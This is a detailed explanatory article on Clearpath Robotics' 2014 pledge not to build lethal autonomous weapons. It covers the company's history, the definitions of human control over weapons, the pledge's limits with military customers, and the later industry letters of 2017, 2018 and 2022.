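# Clearpath Robotics and the first corporate pledge against killer robots

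## The company and the debate it entered

Clearpath Robotics is a Canadian maker of mobile robots based in Kitchener, Ontario. Four engineering students from the University of Waterloo founded it in 2009, and Rockwell Automation, a Milwaukee company that sells factory automation equipment, has owned it since October 2023. On 13 August 2014, Clearpath published an open letter promising not to build lethal autonomous weapons, popularly called "killer robots". The letter defined these as weapon systems in which no human makes the final decision to take a potentially lethal action. No earlier promise of this kind by a company is known. Clearpath kept the military customers it had at the time.

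### A mine-clearing robot and what came of it

The founders were Matt Rendall, Ryan Gariepy, Bryan Webb and Patrick Martinson. All four studied mechatronics, which combines mechanical, electrical and computer engineering, and they first worked with robots on the university's robotics team and then in their final-year project. In the University of Waterloo's *Clearpath Robotics* (2022), Rendall recalled machines spilling from a campus laboratory into one founder's basement.

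The project was a vehicle to clear land mines. *Work Ethic* (Hennessey, 2014) traced the idea to Rendall's fourth-year design team, which took part in a competition for such robots funded by the US Army. So the company's roots are military in a sense, though the task was to remove weapons from the ground.

Rendall later gave a moral reason for founding the company. He told an interviewer, whom Clearpath Robotics (2014) quoted that November, that drones and bomb-disposal robots from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan shaped what the public thought of robots in 2008, and that the students wanted to show the same systems could serve humanitarian ends. By then the pledge was three months old and may have influenced how he remembered the founding. Gariepy's account in Robohub's *Coming of age* (2015) is more ordinary. The founders asked why anybody still had to shovel snow, and saw that sensors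 and batteries were getting cheaper. The evidence for the mine-clearing project is stronger, since Hennessey wrote about it seven months before the pledge.

In 2010 the founders took a small sum from private investors and turned from mine clearing to selling robots to researchers. Clearpath Robotics' *Funding from U.S. venture firm RRE Ventures will help Clearpath* (2015) gives the sum as $360,000, while Clearpath Robotics (2016) gives it as $300,000. Neither announcement specifies a currency for this amount, so one figure may be in Canadian dollars and the other in American dollars.

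Their main product was the Husky, a four-wheeled vehicle that grew out of the competition. An early customer was the University of Toronto, which wanted a stand-in for a Mars rover in a simulation it ran with the Canadian Space Agency. In Plant's *Clearpath's robotic revolution*, Rendall called that job important because it proved that somebody would pay. Many of the other first customers were also Canadian universities. The company turned a profit within 18 months of its launch. By 2015 its range also included the Kingfisher, an unmanned boat, and the Grizzly, a larger utility vehicle.

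A Husky is a general-purpose mobile robot base with no weapon in its design. A laboratory buys the vehicle, adds the sensors or tools its experiment needs and writes software for it, usually on top of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of robot software that many laboratories share. In its early years Clearpath sold only the hardware. The same base can map a mine or carry equipment for an army, which makes it dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The buyer decides most of what the robot does, and the manufacturer has to account for this in any promise about weapons.

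In the University of Waterloo's *Made by Waterloo*, Gariepy has since described Clearpath as unusual among robotics companies for having gone "commercial first", without early venture capital or military funding. That description holds only if one starts counting after the students had left the Army's competition. But the point about venture capital matters for the pledge, because in August 2014 Clearpath was a small, profitable, private company that had not yet sold a stake to any venture fund.

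### From laboratories to factories

In March 2015 Clearpath announced its first venture round, C$14 million (US$11.2 million) led by the American firm RRE Ventures. The announcement repeated the promise about weapons under a heading on ethical robotics, so the new investors knew about it. Rendall told BetaKit for *Clearpath Robotics raises $14 million Series A from RRE & iNovia* that he had wanted an American partner because robotics on the scale he had in mind needed more capital than Canada usually offered.

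Clearpath put the money into a new kind of product, a driverless vehicle called OTTO that carries materials inside factories and warehouses. It launched OTTO in September 2015 and set up a division called OTTO Motors to sell the line. Rendall liked to compare a factory to a small indoor city, with roads, traffic and pedestrians, except that somebody controls who comes in. That made it an easier place for self-driving vehicles than a public street. General Electric and the tractor maker John Deere were among the early users. In October 2016 Clearpath raised another US$30 million from a group led by the Canadian fund iNovia Capital, which included the investment arms of General Electric and Caterpillar. A later round for OTTO Motors reached US$34 million, according to the University of Waterloo's *Alumni robotics company secures more backing*. The three rounds total about US$75 million, nearly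 all of it for moving goods around industrial buildings.

Rockwell Automation also wanted Clearpath for its ability to move parts through factories. When Rockwell Automation (2023) announced on 5 September 2023 that it had agreed to buy the company, it discussed the cost and delay of getting parts to assembly lines and mentioned the research business mostly as history. It completed the purchase on 2 October.

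Newspapers reported a price of up to US$600 million, depending on results. Rockwell expected about $90 million in revenue from Clearpath in the following year, according to Robotics 24/7's *Rockwell Automation Agrees to Acquire Clearpath Robotics, OTTO Motors* (2023), which took the figure from The Globe and Mail. Rockwell Automation's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) gives a more exact price of $609.0 million, net of the cash that Clearpath held. This consisted of $566.0 million in cash and $43.0 million that Rockwell estimated it would later owe the sellers, who could earn up to $50 million if Clearpath met its revenue targets.

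Clearpath fell well short of its targets. Rockwell paid $9.8 million for the first target period, which ended in February 2024, and by that September it valued the payment for the second at only $4.5 million. Together with the cash, the two payments bring the cost to about $580 million. In the year to September 2024, Clearpath and a cybersecurity company that Rockwell bought a month later had combined sales of $83.5 million, less than the $90 million that Rockwell had reportedly expected from Clearpath alone.

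Rockwell has nevertheless kept investing in the factory side. In October 2025, the first OTTO vehicles came off a new line at its Milwaukee headquarters, while production continued in Ontario, according to Rockwell Automation's *First Autonomous Mobile Robots Roll Off the Line* (2025). The vehicles scan their surroundings with lasers more than 30 times a second, build a map from the scans, and share their positions so that each can account for others around a corner.

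Then in November 2026 Rockwell agreed to buy AGILOX, an Austrian maker of autonomous forklifts. In its German-language announcement, *Rockwell Automation unterzeichnet endgültige Vereinbarung zur Übernahme von AGILOX* (2026), Rockwell described the purchase as a step in its strategy for "physical AI", meaning AI that runs machines. The deal should more than double Rockwell's mobile robot business, and Rockwell expects to close it between January and March 2027, its second fiscal quarter (Coppernoll, 2026, *Rockwell Automation, Incorporated, has entered into a definitive agreement*).

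Clearpath Robotics is now the name of the research division, which, like OTTO, is part of Rockwell's Intelligent Devices segment. When the sale closed, Rockwell Automation (2023) still listed the military among the division's markets. Rockwell did not mention the 2014 pledge in either of its two announcements about the purchase.

### Who decides to fire

Most of these robots are autonomous in the everyday sense that they find their own way. The definition of an autonomous weapon in Clearpath's letter depends only on whether a person must give the order to fire. An armed vehicle that steers itself across a field would therefore not qualify if it could not shoot until a soldier gave the order.

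The usual way of sorting weapons by how much control humans have over them comes from *Losing Humanity*, a report that the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012. If a weapon has a human "in the loop", a person must approve each use of force. For example, the crew of an American Reaper drone may sit thousands of kilometres from the aircraft, but one of them must fire each missile.

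A human "on the loop" supervises instead. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, the radar detects an incoming object, and the gun fires if the computer identifies the object as a threat. A sailor can stop the gun but does not have to approve its firing, and may have only seconds to intervene.

When a human is "out of the loop", nobody approves or supervises the attack. The Israeli Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, comes close to this. It circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto the transmitter when it finds one. People choose the area and launch the weapon, but they don't choose which radar it hits.

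Clearpath's wording clearly does not cover the Reaper. The Phalanx is harder to classify, because one could say that the computer makes the final decision or that the sailor does by not pressing the button. Even with the Harpy, a defender could argue that the person who launches it makes the final decision. Much of the later diplomatic argument has been about such cases and how much a person must know and control before a decision counts as theirs.

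In practice, one machine can also belong to more than one category. Samsung built a sentry gun for the border between North and South Korea. *Losing Humanity* described it as unable to fire without a human command, but also quoted an engineering magazine's report that it had an automatic mode. If both accounts were right, changing a setting would turn a permitted weapon into a killer robot, and an inspector could not tell which it was by looking at the gun.

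### The argument in 2013 and 2014

Researchers had been arguing about killer robots for some years before governments took up the issue. Robohub's *Clearpath’s public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014) points to a pair of interviews from 2009 with Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, and Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist. Sharkey held that no robot could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter or judge whether an attack's harm to civilians was out of proportion to its military value, both of which the laws of war require. Arkin answered that soldiers often fail at this too because they shoot out of fear or anger, whereas a robot has no life of its own to protect and can hold its fire. He argued that if software could be made to follow the rules better than people do, a ban would lead to more deaths.

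Much of this is an empirical disagreement about what software will be able to do, and neither man could settle it in 2009. In 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics to which Sharkey belonged, drafted a public call for a ban, but only a handful of people signed it.

*Losing Humanity* brought a large human rights organisation into the dispute. It asked states to ban fully autonomous weapons by treaty before anyone had them. It repeated Sharkey's arguments and added that if a robot killed unlawfully, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible, whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. It also asked roboticists to draw up a code of conduct for their own research, so the idea that robot builders had duties in this area was circulating well before Clearpath acted on it. Two days after the report appeared, the US Department of Defense issued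 a directive on autonomy in weapons, which required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is a looser standard than a human in the loop, because a person does not have to approve each shot.

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, published a report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. Heyns accepted some of Arkin's arguments, for instance that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge, but he doubted that this was enough. He argued that even a robot that obeyed the law might wrong the people it killed, because no human would have weighed the decision to take their lives. He also warned that states might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. He asked each state to halt the testing, production and use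 of such weapons until there were international rules, which was less than a ban. Gariepy told Robohub that Clearpath had followed the issue closely since that report.

The same month, a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots that seeks an international ban. Its founders included Human Rights Watch, the robot arms control committee and Mines Action Canada, which came from the movement against land mines. That movement had won a ban treaty in 1997, and the Canadian government hosted the signing. The campaigners hoped to win another ban, this time before the weapon was in wide use.

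States took up the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and some mines. In 1995 its members had set an encouraging precedent by banning lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. But members decide by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can block a decision. The members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and the first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2014. It lasted four days and was informal, with no power to negotiate a treaty. The convention had 117 member states at the time, and 87 countries attended, by Robohub's count.

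The members would decide at their annual meeting that November whether to continue the talks. By the summer of 2014, many academics and activists supported the Campaign, but no company that made robots for profit had yet done so.

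## What the 2014 pledge forbids and how it works with military customers

Clearpath took about eight months to reach its position. Just before Christmas 2013, its employees spent a Friday afternoon debating lethal autonomous weapons. The company then held an internal poll, after which Gariepy, the chief technology officer, drafted the letter. Robohub reported that the company acted on the wishes of its 56 employees, but gave no figures for the poll. Gariepy wrote in the letter that the team had argued over the pros and cons at length and that "we, as a whole" thought the harm outweighed the benefits, so a few employees may have disagreed.

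It is hard to prove that no company had made such a promise before. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted the letter in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* and called it only "believed to be the first" declaration of its kind by a company. Business Insider ran the story as an exclusive, and Hennessey (2014) repeated its headline to Clearpath's readers without that caution in *Here’s the World’s First Robotics Company to Pledge*. Individuals had acted earlier. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had collected nearly 300 signatures from roboticists and computer professionals in 2013, and it welcomed Clearpath as the first entire company to join them.

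### What Gariepy wrote

Gariepy objected only to machines that could kill without a human making the final decision, not to all machines built for armies or all machines that act without human direction.

Gariepy granted Arkin's main point, that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under fire than a frightened soldier. But a robot would not refuse an inhumane order, he argued, and for the foreseeable future no computer could judge whether a target was legitimate or the force proportionate. He also expected the owners of such weapons to value human life less. Better software could weaken the objection about judging targets, but it would not resolve the concern about owners, and weapons that worked well might make that problem worse. Gariepy concluded that no nation was ready for killer robots, that nothing justified their existence, and that there should be an international ban.

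Clearpath "vouched to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop" in a company statement that the Campaign quoted above Gariepy's letter. In the letter itself, Gariepy argued at length for a ban but never explicitly wrote that Clearpath would not build the weapons.

Clearpath soon widened its promise. On 21 October 2014, Gariepy spoke beside Christof Heyns at a side event of the UN General Assembly in New York. He said the company would also turn down "any opportunities brought to us by others which might encourage their developments" (Clearpath Robotics, 2014). In September 2015, Morley's *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy* described a company policy of refusing any work related to robotics for such weapons. A promise not to manufacture a weapon leaves a company free to supply software for one, and these wider versions rule out most work of that kind.

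Gariepy was equally clear that Clearpath would keep its military clients and continue building autonomous machines for them, "especially" for work that civilians also need done. He named reconnaissance, logistics and search and rescue, but his use of "especially" means he did not limit the company's military work to these areas.

### Odd errors, cheap parts and a "flash war"

Gariepy gave his more technical reasons in talks. One was a lunchtime talk in Geneva, where the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their second informal meeting on the subject from 13 to 17 April 2015. The 50 campaigners who attended included industry representatives, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015). The New Atlantis (2015), an American magazine, described Gariepy's talk on its blog. Mark Gubrud probably wrote the post, since he delivered ICRAC's opening statement at the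 meeting, according to the committee's *Mark Gubrud*, and the blogger called the Campaign's experts "my colleagues" in another post of the same series.

Gariepy told the Geneva audience that more flexible robots are usually harder to predict, and he worried that armies would choose flexibility. His example was the neural network, a program that learns to recognise things from large numbers of examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had just told the meeting that such networks outdid people at classifying images. Gariepy pointed out that they also made mistakes no person would make. They mistook uniform patterns for familiar objects. They also failed to recognise pictures they had previously recognised if someone made changes too small for a human to see, and an enemy could make such changes on purpose.

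In 2018 or early 2019, he gave an example from Clearpath's own factory vehicles in a talk for Project Ploughshares, a disarmament group in Waterloo. According to a report by Communitech, a local organisation for technology companies, one network that OTTO Motors tried would periodically identify other OTTO vehicles as household furniture. This is little evidence of how often a weapon would pick the wrong target, but it helps explain why testing is difficult, since few engineers would think to check whether a network mistakes a factory vehicle for furniture.

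He also worried about how cheap autonomous weapons could be. When Fast Company asked him in 2014 how far off weapons that fire by themselves were, he answered, "we can do it right now, with parts I bought off the Internet" (excerpted in Robohub's *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot*, 2014). He told the delegates in New York much the same, saying that safe autonomous weapons were a long way off, but unsafe ones were already possible and cheap enough for non-state armed groups.

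If anybody can build such a weapon from ordinary parts, one company's pledge not to build them won't prevent anyone else from doing so. Gariepy told the Ploughshares audience that Clearpath could not stop this on its own.

Gariepy compared a "flash war" to a stock market crash, which trading programs sometimes cause by reacting to one another. An exchange can reverse the trades afterwards. He imagined autonomous weapons on both sides of a disputed border and a single fault, such as a missed test. One side's machines fire, the other side's return fire, and the fighting escalates before any person can step in. This is a thought experiment, since no such war has happened. But it is a stronger argument than the furniture example, because every machine could be working as designed after the first fault, so better image recognition would not remove the danger.

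### Which jobs the pledge rules out

Clearpath has had many customers in the military and the defence industry. In August 2014 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed Canada's Department of National Defence and the US Department of Defense among Clearpath's clients. Gariepy told Morley that the company worked with the research arms of the US Navy, Army and Air Force. In July 2018 Clearpath featured US Army researchers who were using a Husky to develop a "reliable teammate" for soldiers. At the Ploughshares talk, Gariepy said its customers also included Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and, he believed, every branch of the American and Canadian forces. Vice had argued in 2014 that the pledge might not matter much until arms makers like Northrop Grumman joined in.

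Reconnaissance is the easiest job to classify because the letter expressly allows it. A Husky that drives ahead of a patrol and sends back pictures takes no lethal action. Its use is allowed even if soldiers then shoot people it finds, as long as a soldier makes the decision. If the pictures went straight to a gun that fired by itself, the gun would be a lethal autonomous weapon, and supplying the Husky for that purpose would be the kind of opportunity Gariepy ruled out in New York.

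Over beers beside Lake Geneva, The New Atlantis blogger asked Gariepy to consider a harder case, in which a client has an autonomous tank and wants Clearpath to work only on the navigation, so that the tank doesn't run anybody over, and not on the fire controls. Gariepy refused at once: "You just admitted it's a lethal autonomous weapon." He could have taken the job if Clearpath had promised only not to manufacture such weapons. It isn't clear that the tank meets the 2014 definition, since a tank can drive itself while a gunner decides when to shoot. Gariepy either assumed that this one also fired by itself or was ready to turn down more work than the pledge required.

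He would not give an answer on the next two cases. One was a drone armed with a taser that patrols a private estate. Tasers occasionally kill, so the words "potentially lethal" might cover it. The other was a missile that used an algorithm, covered by a Clearpath patent, to steer away if it detected a human being. The letter is about machines that decide to kill, and this algorithm would only prevent a strike. However, such a feature could make an autonomous missile easier to justify, and so encourage its development.

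Gariepy replied that he had a business to run and that the campaigners should think about it and tell him what to do. He did not think a private company had to settle its policy on them beforehand, since he was free to judge each case when it came up, or to think again later. He wanted a law, partly so that he would not have to decide. Until there is one, outsiders can predict from the letter how Clearpath will treat clear cases, but Gariepy, or whoever holds his job, will decide borderline ones as they arise. HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies* raised another borderline case, missile defences that react faster than anybody could approve, and argued that such cases were no reason to give up the aim.

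The pledge permits a robot with a machine gun that a soldier fires by remote control, because a human makes the final decision. Clearpath could have sold one without breaking the pledge, though there is no sign that it did. The joint letter it signed with five other companies in 2022 is stricter, because it objects to weapons on robots that are "remotely or autonomously operated" (Fortune, 2022).

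The 2014 letter does not specify how much a person must know before approving a shot. On a literal reading, someone who presses "yes" a second after the computer suggests a target has made the final decision. Governments had noticed this problem by the time of the Geneva meeting. By Wareham's count, two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening debate referred to "meaningful", "effective" or "adequate" human control, although France found "meaningful" too vague. Gariepy's definition is easier to apply than the states' terms, but less human control is enough to satisfy it.

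### The armed robot in the pictures

At the Ploughshares talk, Gariepy said somebody had shown him pictures of Clearpath's robots carrying automatic weapons. Clearpath had sold the robot in the pictures to a university, and he believed the university had lent it to a private company. "We had no control over this," he said.

The story depends on his account, and Communitech gave no names or date. It also doesn't show that anybody had built a killer robot, because an automatic weapon keeps firing while somebody holds the trigger, and a person may have been meant to do that from a distance.

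Gariepy told the story to answer people who think Clearpath should not sell to defence contractors. He is right that refusing those sales would not have kept the gun off this robot, but the pledge did not prevent it either. Clearpath sold to about 500 universities at the time and could hardly monitor how each robot was used.

Clearpath can decide whom to deal with next. Gariepy said that militaries and defence firms "self-select", and that those that want autonomous weapons stay away from Clearpath because they know they could not get follow-up contracts or support. This is plausible for an army that plans to run a fleet of robots for ten years and will need parts and repairs, but less plausible for a company that wants one chassis for a prototype. The effect also can't be measured, because nobody can count the customers who stayed away.

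Clearpath Robotics' standard contract, the *Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), also lets the company decline to supply certain customers and require full details of what a robot is for and where it will end up. If a customer does not provide a satisfactory statement, Clearpath may end the agreement at once. These powers are most useful before delivery, because ownership passes to the customer on full payment and the terms provide for repossession only where money is still owing.

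No clause forbids a customer to arm a robot. The nearest thing is an acknowledgement that adding components may make the equipment less safe. Reselling a robot without Clearpath's consent voids the warranty, but the warranty lasts only twelve months, and the university in Gariepy's story had lent its robot, which is not a sale. (These terms are from October 2020, after the talk, so a different version will have applied to that robot.)

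Losing support would not disable a Husky either. Much of its software is ROS, which anyone can download. ROS's developers conceded in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* that their licences made it difficult or impossible to keep ROS out of weapons.

### Whether the pledge cost anything

Clearpath presented the pledge as a sacrifice. Gariepy wrote that the company had more to lose than others might, and its statement spoke of putting ethics before "potential future revenue". Paul Hannon, who ran Mines Action Canada, told Robohub that the risk was probably greater for a Canadian company than for an American one. Much research money comes from outside Canada, especially from the United States, and a pledge like this could deter the partners who provide access to it. Clearpath also could not point to support from its own government, which had not yet taken a position.

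The New Atlantis blogger was not convinced, arguing that Clearpath probably stood to gain more from free publicity than it could lose. In the blogger's view, military research had supplied technology to civilian industry during the Cold War, but by 2015 technology mostly flowed the other way, so a robot maker's prospects depended less on armies than they once had. If the blogger was Gubrud, this doubt came from a supporter of the pledge's cause.

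Gariepy partly conceded the point, telling the blogger that the pledge had helped him recruit excellent engineers who preferred to work with a clear conscience. A few months later he told Morley that many applicants had expressed interest in the issue, which the company had not expected. A year after the letter, he still said Clearpath expected that it "might have a partial loss in military contracts at some point", and he did not name a contract that it had already lost.

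Clearpath grew from 56 employees in August 2014 to 70 that October, about 80 in April 2015 and 100 by September, an increase of nearly 80 per cent in thirteen months. This growth makes it unlikely that the pledge seriously damaged the company, but it does not show that the pledge helped. By then Clearpath also had its first venture capital and the OTTO line to build, and either would have been reason enough to hire.

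The pledge probably cost Clearpath little in its first year, but this is only a guess, because there is no public list of the contracts that the company refused or never got. A navy or army laboratory that bought a Husky for navigation experiments had no reason to leave over a promise about whether a person or a machine fires a gun.

### Gariepy in 2026, and the pledge under Rockwell

In *Q&A*, an April 2026 interview for BetaKit, Scott read Gariepy's call for a ban back to him and asked where he now stood on military robots. Gariepy, by then Rockwell's vice-president of robotics, said he supported their use in logistics, search and rescue, reconnaissance and training. He added, "Even weaponized robots, to some degree, for military purposes, are things that I support." He wanted reasonable controls and certification for them, and a human who remained accountable.

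This is consistent with the 2014 letter, which never ruled out an armed robot if a person controlled the trigger. Three of his four unarmed uses are the ones he listed in 2014. He still distrusts the software, and argued that an AI that misquotes an article should not decide whether to use lethal force. He also agreed with the AI company Anthropic that language models should not choose targets. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons.

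His requirement for human control has loosened, though. In 2014 he wanted a person to make the final decision to take lethal action. In the Ploughshares talk he called for "traceable, failsafe, human control". In 2026 he wanted accountability to lie with a human "at some point", so that nobody could blame a war crime on the system. A commander can be accountable for a weapon that picks its own targets after launch, so such a weapon might meet his 2026 conditions if engineers had tested and certified it. This is exactly the kind of weapon he wanted to ban in 2014. When Scott asked him directly where to draw the line on lethal force, he returned to accountability, certification and testing. He did not renew the call for a ban in the published interview, though Scott edited it for length and may have cut relevant remarks.

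The change of tone is greater if he is compared with his co-founder, Rendall, who said in Clearpath Robotics (2017) that everyone had a responsibility to define policy against "lethal use of the technology". Taken literally, that would rule out all armed robots, including those fired by a person, but the announcement was about autonomous weapons and he may have meant only those.

Gariepy was giving his own views in 2026, and Scott did not ask whether the pledge still bound the company. No public statement since Rockwell bought the company in 2023 settles the question. In July 2026 Clearpath Robotics' website, now under Rockwell's name, still had its report on the 2014 UN event and its 2017 announcement, but no newer policy statement beside them.

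Rockwell Automation's general sales contract, *Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), forbids uses that export law prohibits, such as nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, but does not mention autonomous weapons. It may not apply to a Husky, since the company's *Legal Notices* assign it to products sold under two other brands, Allen-Bradley and Rockwell Software.

The pledge may still be in force, or it may have lapsed without an announcement. Because it was a public promise and not a contract with a customer, Rockwell could probably drop it without owing anyone anything. The self-selection Gariepy described also depends on buyers knowing the company's position, and since 2023 defence contractors have had to ask the company what it is.

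## The joint letters of 2017, 2018 and 2022 and later company limits on weapons

When Clearpath published its pledge in August 2014, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged other companies to do the same, and Gariepy told CBC Radio that he hoped they would. None seems to have done so for the next three years. According to *Open Letter to UN*, a page from the University of New South Wales in Sydney, Clearpath was still the only company that had formally called for a ban when a group of founders wrote to the United Nations in August 2017. The university had some reason to stress how new the letter was, since one of its professors had organised it.

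### The founders' letter of 2017

Toby Walsh, a professor who works on AI, released the letter on 21 August 2017 at the opening of a large AI conference in Melbourne. By then the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had set up a formal group of experts on autonomous weapons. The group's first meeting had been due to start that day, but the UN had cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions. The founders complained about this and asked governments to "double their efforts" at the next meeting, in November.

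Gariepy was the first to sign, according to Clearpath Robotics (2017), and 116 founders from 26 countries had signed by the launch. UNSW later counted 137 founders from 28 countries. The copy in Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) shows 110 signatures because it counts co-founders who signed together as one. The signatories included Elon Musk; Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company DeepMind; and Brian Gerkey, whose organisation develops the robot software ROS.

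Clearpath described the 2017 letter as being "on the international ban of lethal autonomous weapons", but the word "ban" does not appear in it. The founders asked governments to find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and avoid their destabilising effects. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the accompanying press release, which did ask for a ban. Some founders may have been willing to sign a plea for protection but not a call for a ban, so the 116 signatures should not count as endorsements of Clearpath's position.

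The founders also made no promises about their own businesses. They wrote "as companies building the technologies" that others might turn into weapons, but a founder could have signed the letter and then taken a contract for such a weapon without breaking any commitment in it.

The letter is one of the few documents that link Clearpath to what other companies did. Gariepy signed first, and the organiser's university named Clearpath as the forerunner, so he probably helped to start the letter. It is unclear whether anyone else signed because of Clearpath, as none of the signers is on record as saying so.

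### The 2018 pledge

A year later Walsh helped to organise an actual pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched it on 18 July 2018 at the same conference, held that year in Stockholm. Signers of the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promise not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support such work. Clearpath signed as "Clearpath Robotics/OTTO Motors", the names of its two divisions, and Gariepy signed again in his own name.

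This wording covers more than Clearpath's 2014 promise not to manufacture such weapons. The client from Gariepy's conversation in Geneva, for example, wanted help only with the navigation of an autonomous tank. If the tank fires by itself, working on its navigation counts as supporting its development, and a signer has to refuse the job.

In *About the LAWS Pledge*, Conn (2018) defined a lethal autonomous weapon in almost the same way as Clearpath, but excluded systems that only defend against other weapons. This excludes the Phalanx gun, at least when it shoots at missiles, a case the 2014 wording left unclear. However, the exclusion appears in the Institute's press release, not in the pledge itself.

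The same press release said AI leaders had taken concrete action against these weapons "for the first time". Clearpath, which the release named as a signer, had done so four years earlier.

More than 160 organisations from 36 countries had signed by the launch, along with 2,400 individuals. The list of organisations has since grown to about 260 entries, but that number overstates the success of the idea that Clearpath started. Two companies appear twice, and one entry consists only of the word "founder". The list also includes the California Transhumanist Party and the Sisters of St. Francis, an order of nuns that gives up nothing by promising not to build killer robots.

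The signatures that matter come from organisations with relevant technology, such as Clearpath, Google DeepMind and Britain's Shadow Robot Company. Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics, the two arms makers that Gariepy had named as Clearpath customers, are not on the list. The pledge also provides no way to check whether signers keep it.

### Guns on general-purpose robots

By 2022 robot makers had a more immediate problem, because people were posting videos of commercial robots with guns strapped to their backs. Crowe (2022) noted in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* that some of these robots came from companies that then signed an open letter against weaponizing robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) listed the six signers of the letter, published on 6 October, as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics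 and Unitree Robotics. Boston Dynamics is an American company known for Spot, a four-legged "robot dog", and Unitree is a Chinese company that sells much cheaper robot dogs.

Clearpath helped write the 2022 letter. Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, wrote on its website that the letter came out of a year of discussion with Clearpath and the other four companies. Gerkey of Open Robotics had also signed the 2017 letter with Gariepy, so the two companies had worked on the same cause before. Boston Dynamics seems to have taken the lead, though, and the companies referred only in passing to "those of us who have spoken on this issue in the past".

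In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the six companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and not to support others who did. They also promised to check, "when possible", what customers planned to do with the robots, and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk.

The companies made no exception for weapons with a human in the loop. Clearpath may not fit a rifle to a Husky, or help an army do so, even if a soldier would fire it by remote control. The 2014 pledge allows such remote-controlled weapons. Gariepy worried in 2014 about machines deciding to kill, while the six companies worried mainly about misuse by "untrustworthy people" and about losing the public trust they needed to sell robots for offices and homes.

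The six robot makers added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use". Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, took this to mean that they accepted armed robots as long as private citizens and companies did not have them. This reading probably overstates what the letter allows armies to do, because the sentence is about existing technologies and the promise not to arm the companies' own robots has no exemption for governments.

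Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the letter, but Catherine Connolly noted in the group's *Robotics industry takes a stand* that the companies could still work with armies and police forces on other kinds of robots. Boston Dynamics belongs to the Korean group Hyundai. Another Hyundai company, Hyundai Rotem, was developing an armed walking robot for counter-terrorism missions and had based a different military robot on Spot. Boston Dynamics' promise therefore does not stop Hyundai's other companies from building armed robots.

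This gap may also explain how Gariepy could express support for some weaponized military robots in 2026. He did not mention the 2022 letter, but his support would not contradict it if he meant machines designed as weapons from the start.

The letter permits unarmed work for governments, and such work has continued. Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that the US immigration agency, ICE, has a contract to use Spot to search dangerous places such as tunnels at the Mexican border.

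Boston Dynamics has written its promise into its sales contract. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) voids the warranty if a customer intentionally uses Spot to harm or intimidate a person or an animal, as a weapon, or "to enable any weapon". Clearpath's 2020 contract had no such clause. But Spot's standard warranty lasts only a year, and losing it would do little to deter an army that wants to put a rifle on a robot.

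| Document | Who made a promise | What they may not do | What they may still do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pledge | Clearpath | Manufacture weapons that kill without a human's final decision | Build armed robots that a person fires; other military work | None in the letter |
| 2017 letter | Nobody | Nothing, since the founders only asked governments to act | Anything | None |
| 2018 pledge | Organisations and individuals, including Clearpath and Google DeepMind | Take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons | Work on weapons under human control | None in the pledge |
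| 2022 letter | Six robotics companies, including Clearpath | Arm their general-purpose robots or help others to, whoever fires | Unarmed work for armies and police; robots of other kinds | Customer checks "when possible"; Boston Dynamics also voids the warranty |

### What happened to Unitree's robots

Unitree's pledge was in doubt from the start. When the letter came out, Military Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized* (2022) noted that a July 2022 video had shown one of the company's robot dogs firing a gun, which a Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly fitted. Russian media also reported on a Unitree dog with a rocket launcher. A Unitree co-founder told the South China Morning Post that the company's robots were for civilian use only and that it had not known about the one with the rocket launcher. The company blamed resellers, whose sales it could not trace.

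After Unitree signed the letter, its robots appeared with weapons in military tests and exercises. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and other business risks, has compiled the longest list of cases. US Marines tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in November 2023. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree robots in a joint exercise with Cambodia, including one that carried an automatic rifle and had the maker's name clearly visible, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon*. In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a Unitree Go2 fires at a target while soldiers run beside it. That July a vocational college in Chongqing held a military exercise with two Unitree dogs, one of which launched a rocket across the athletics field.

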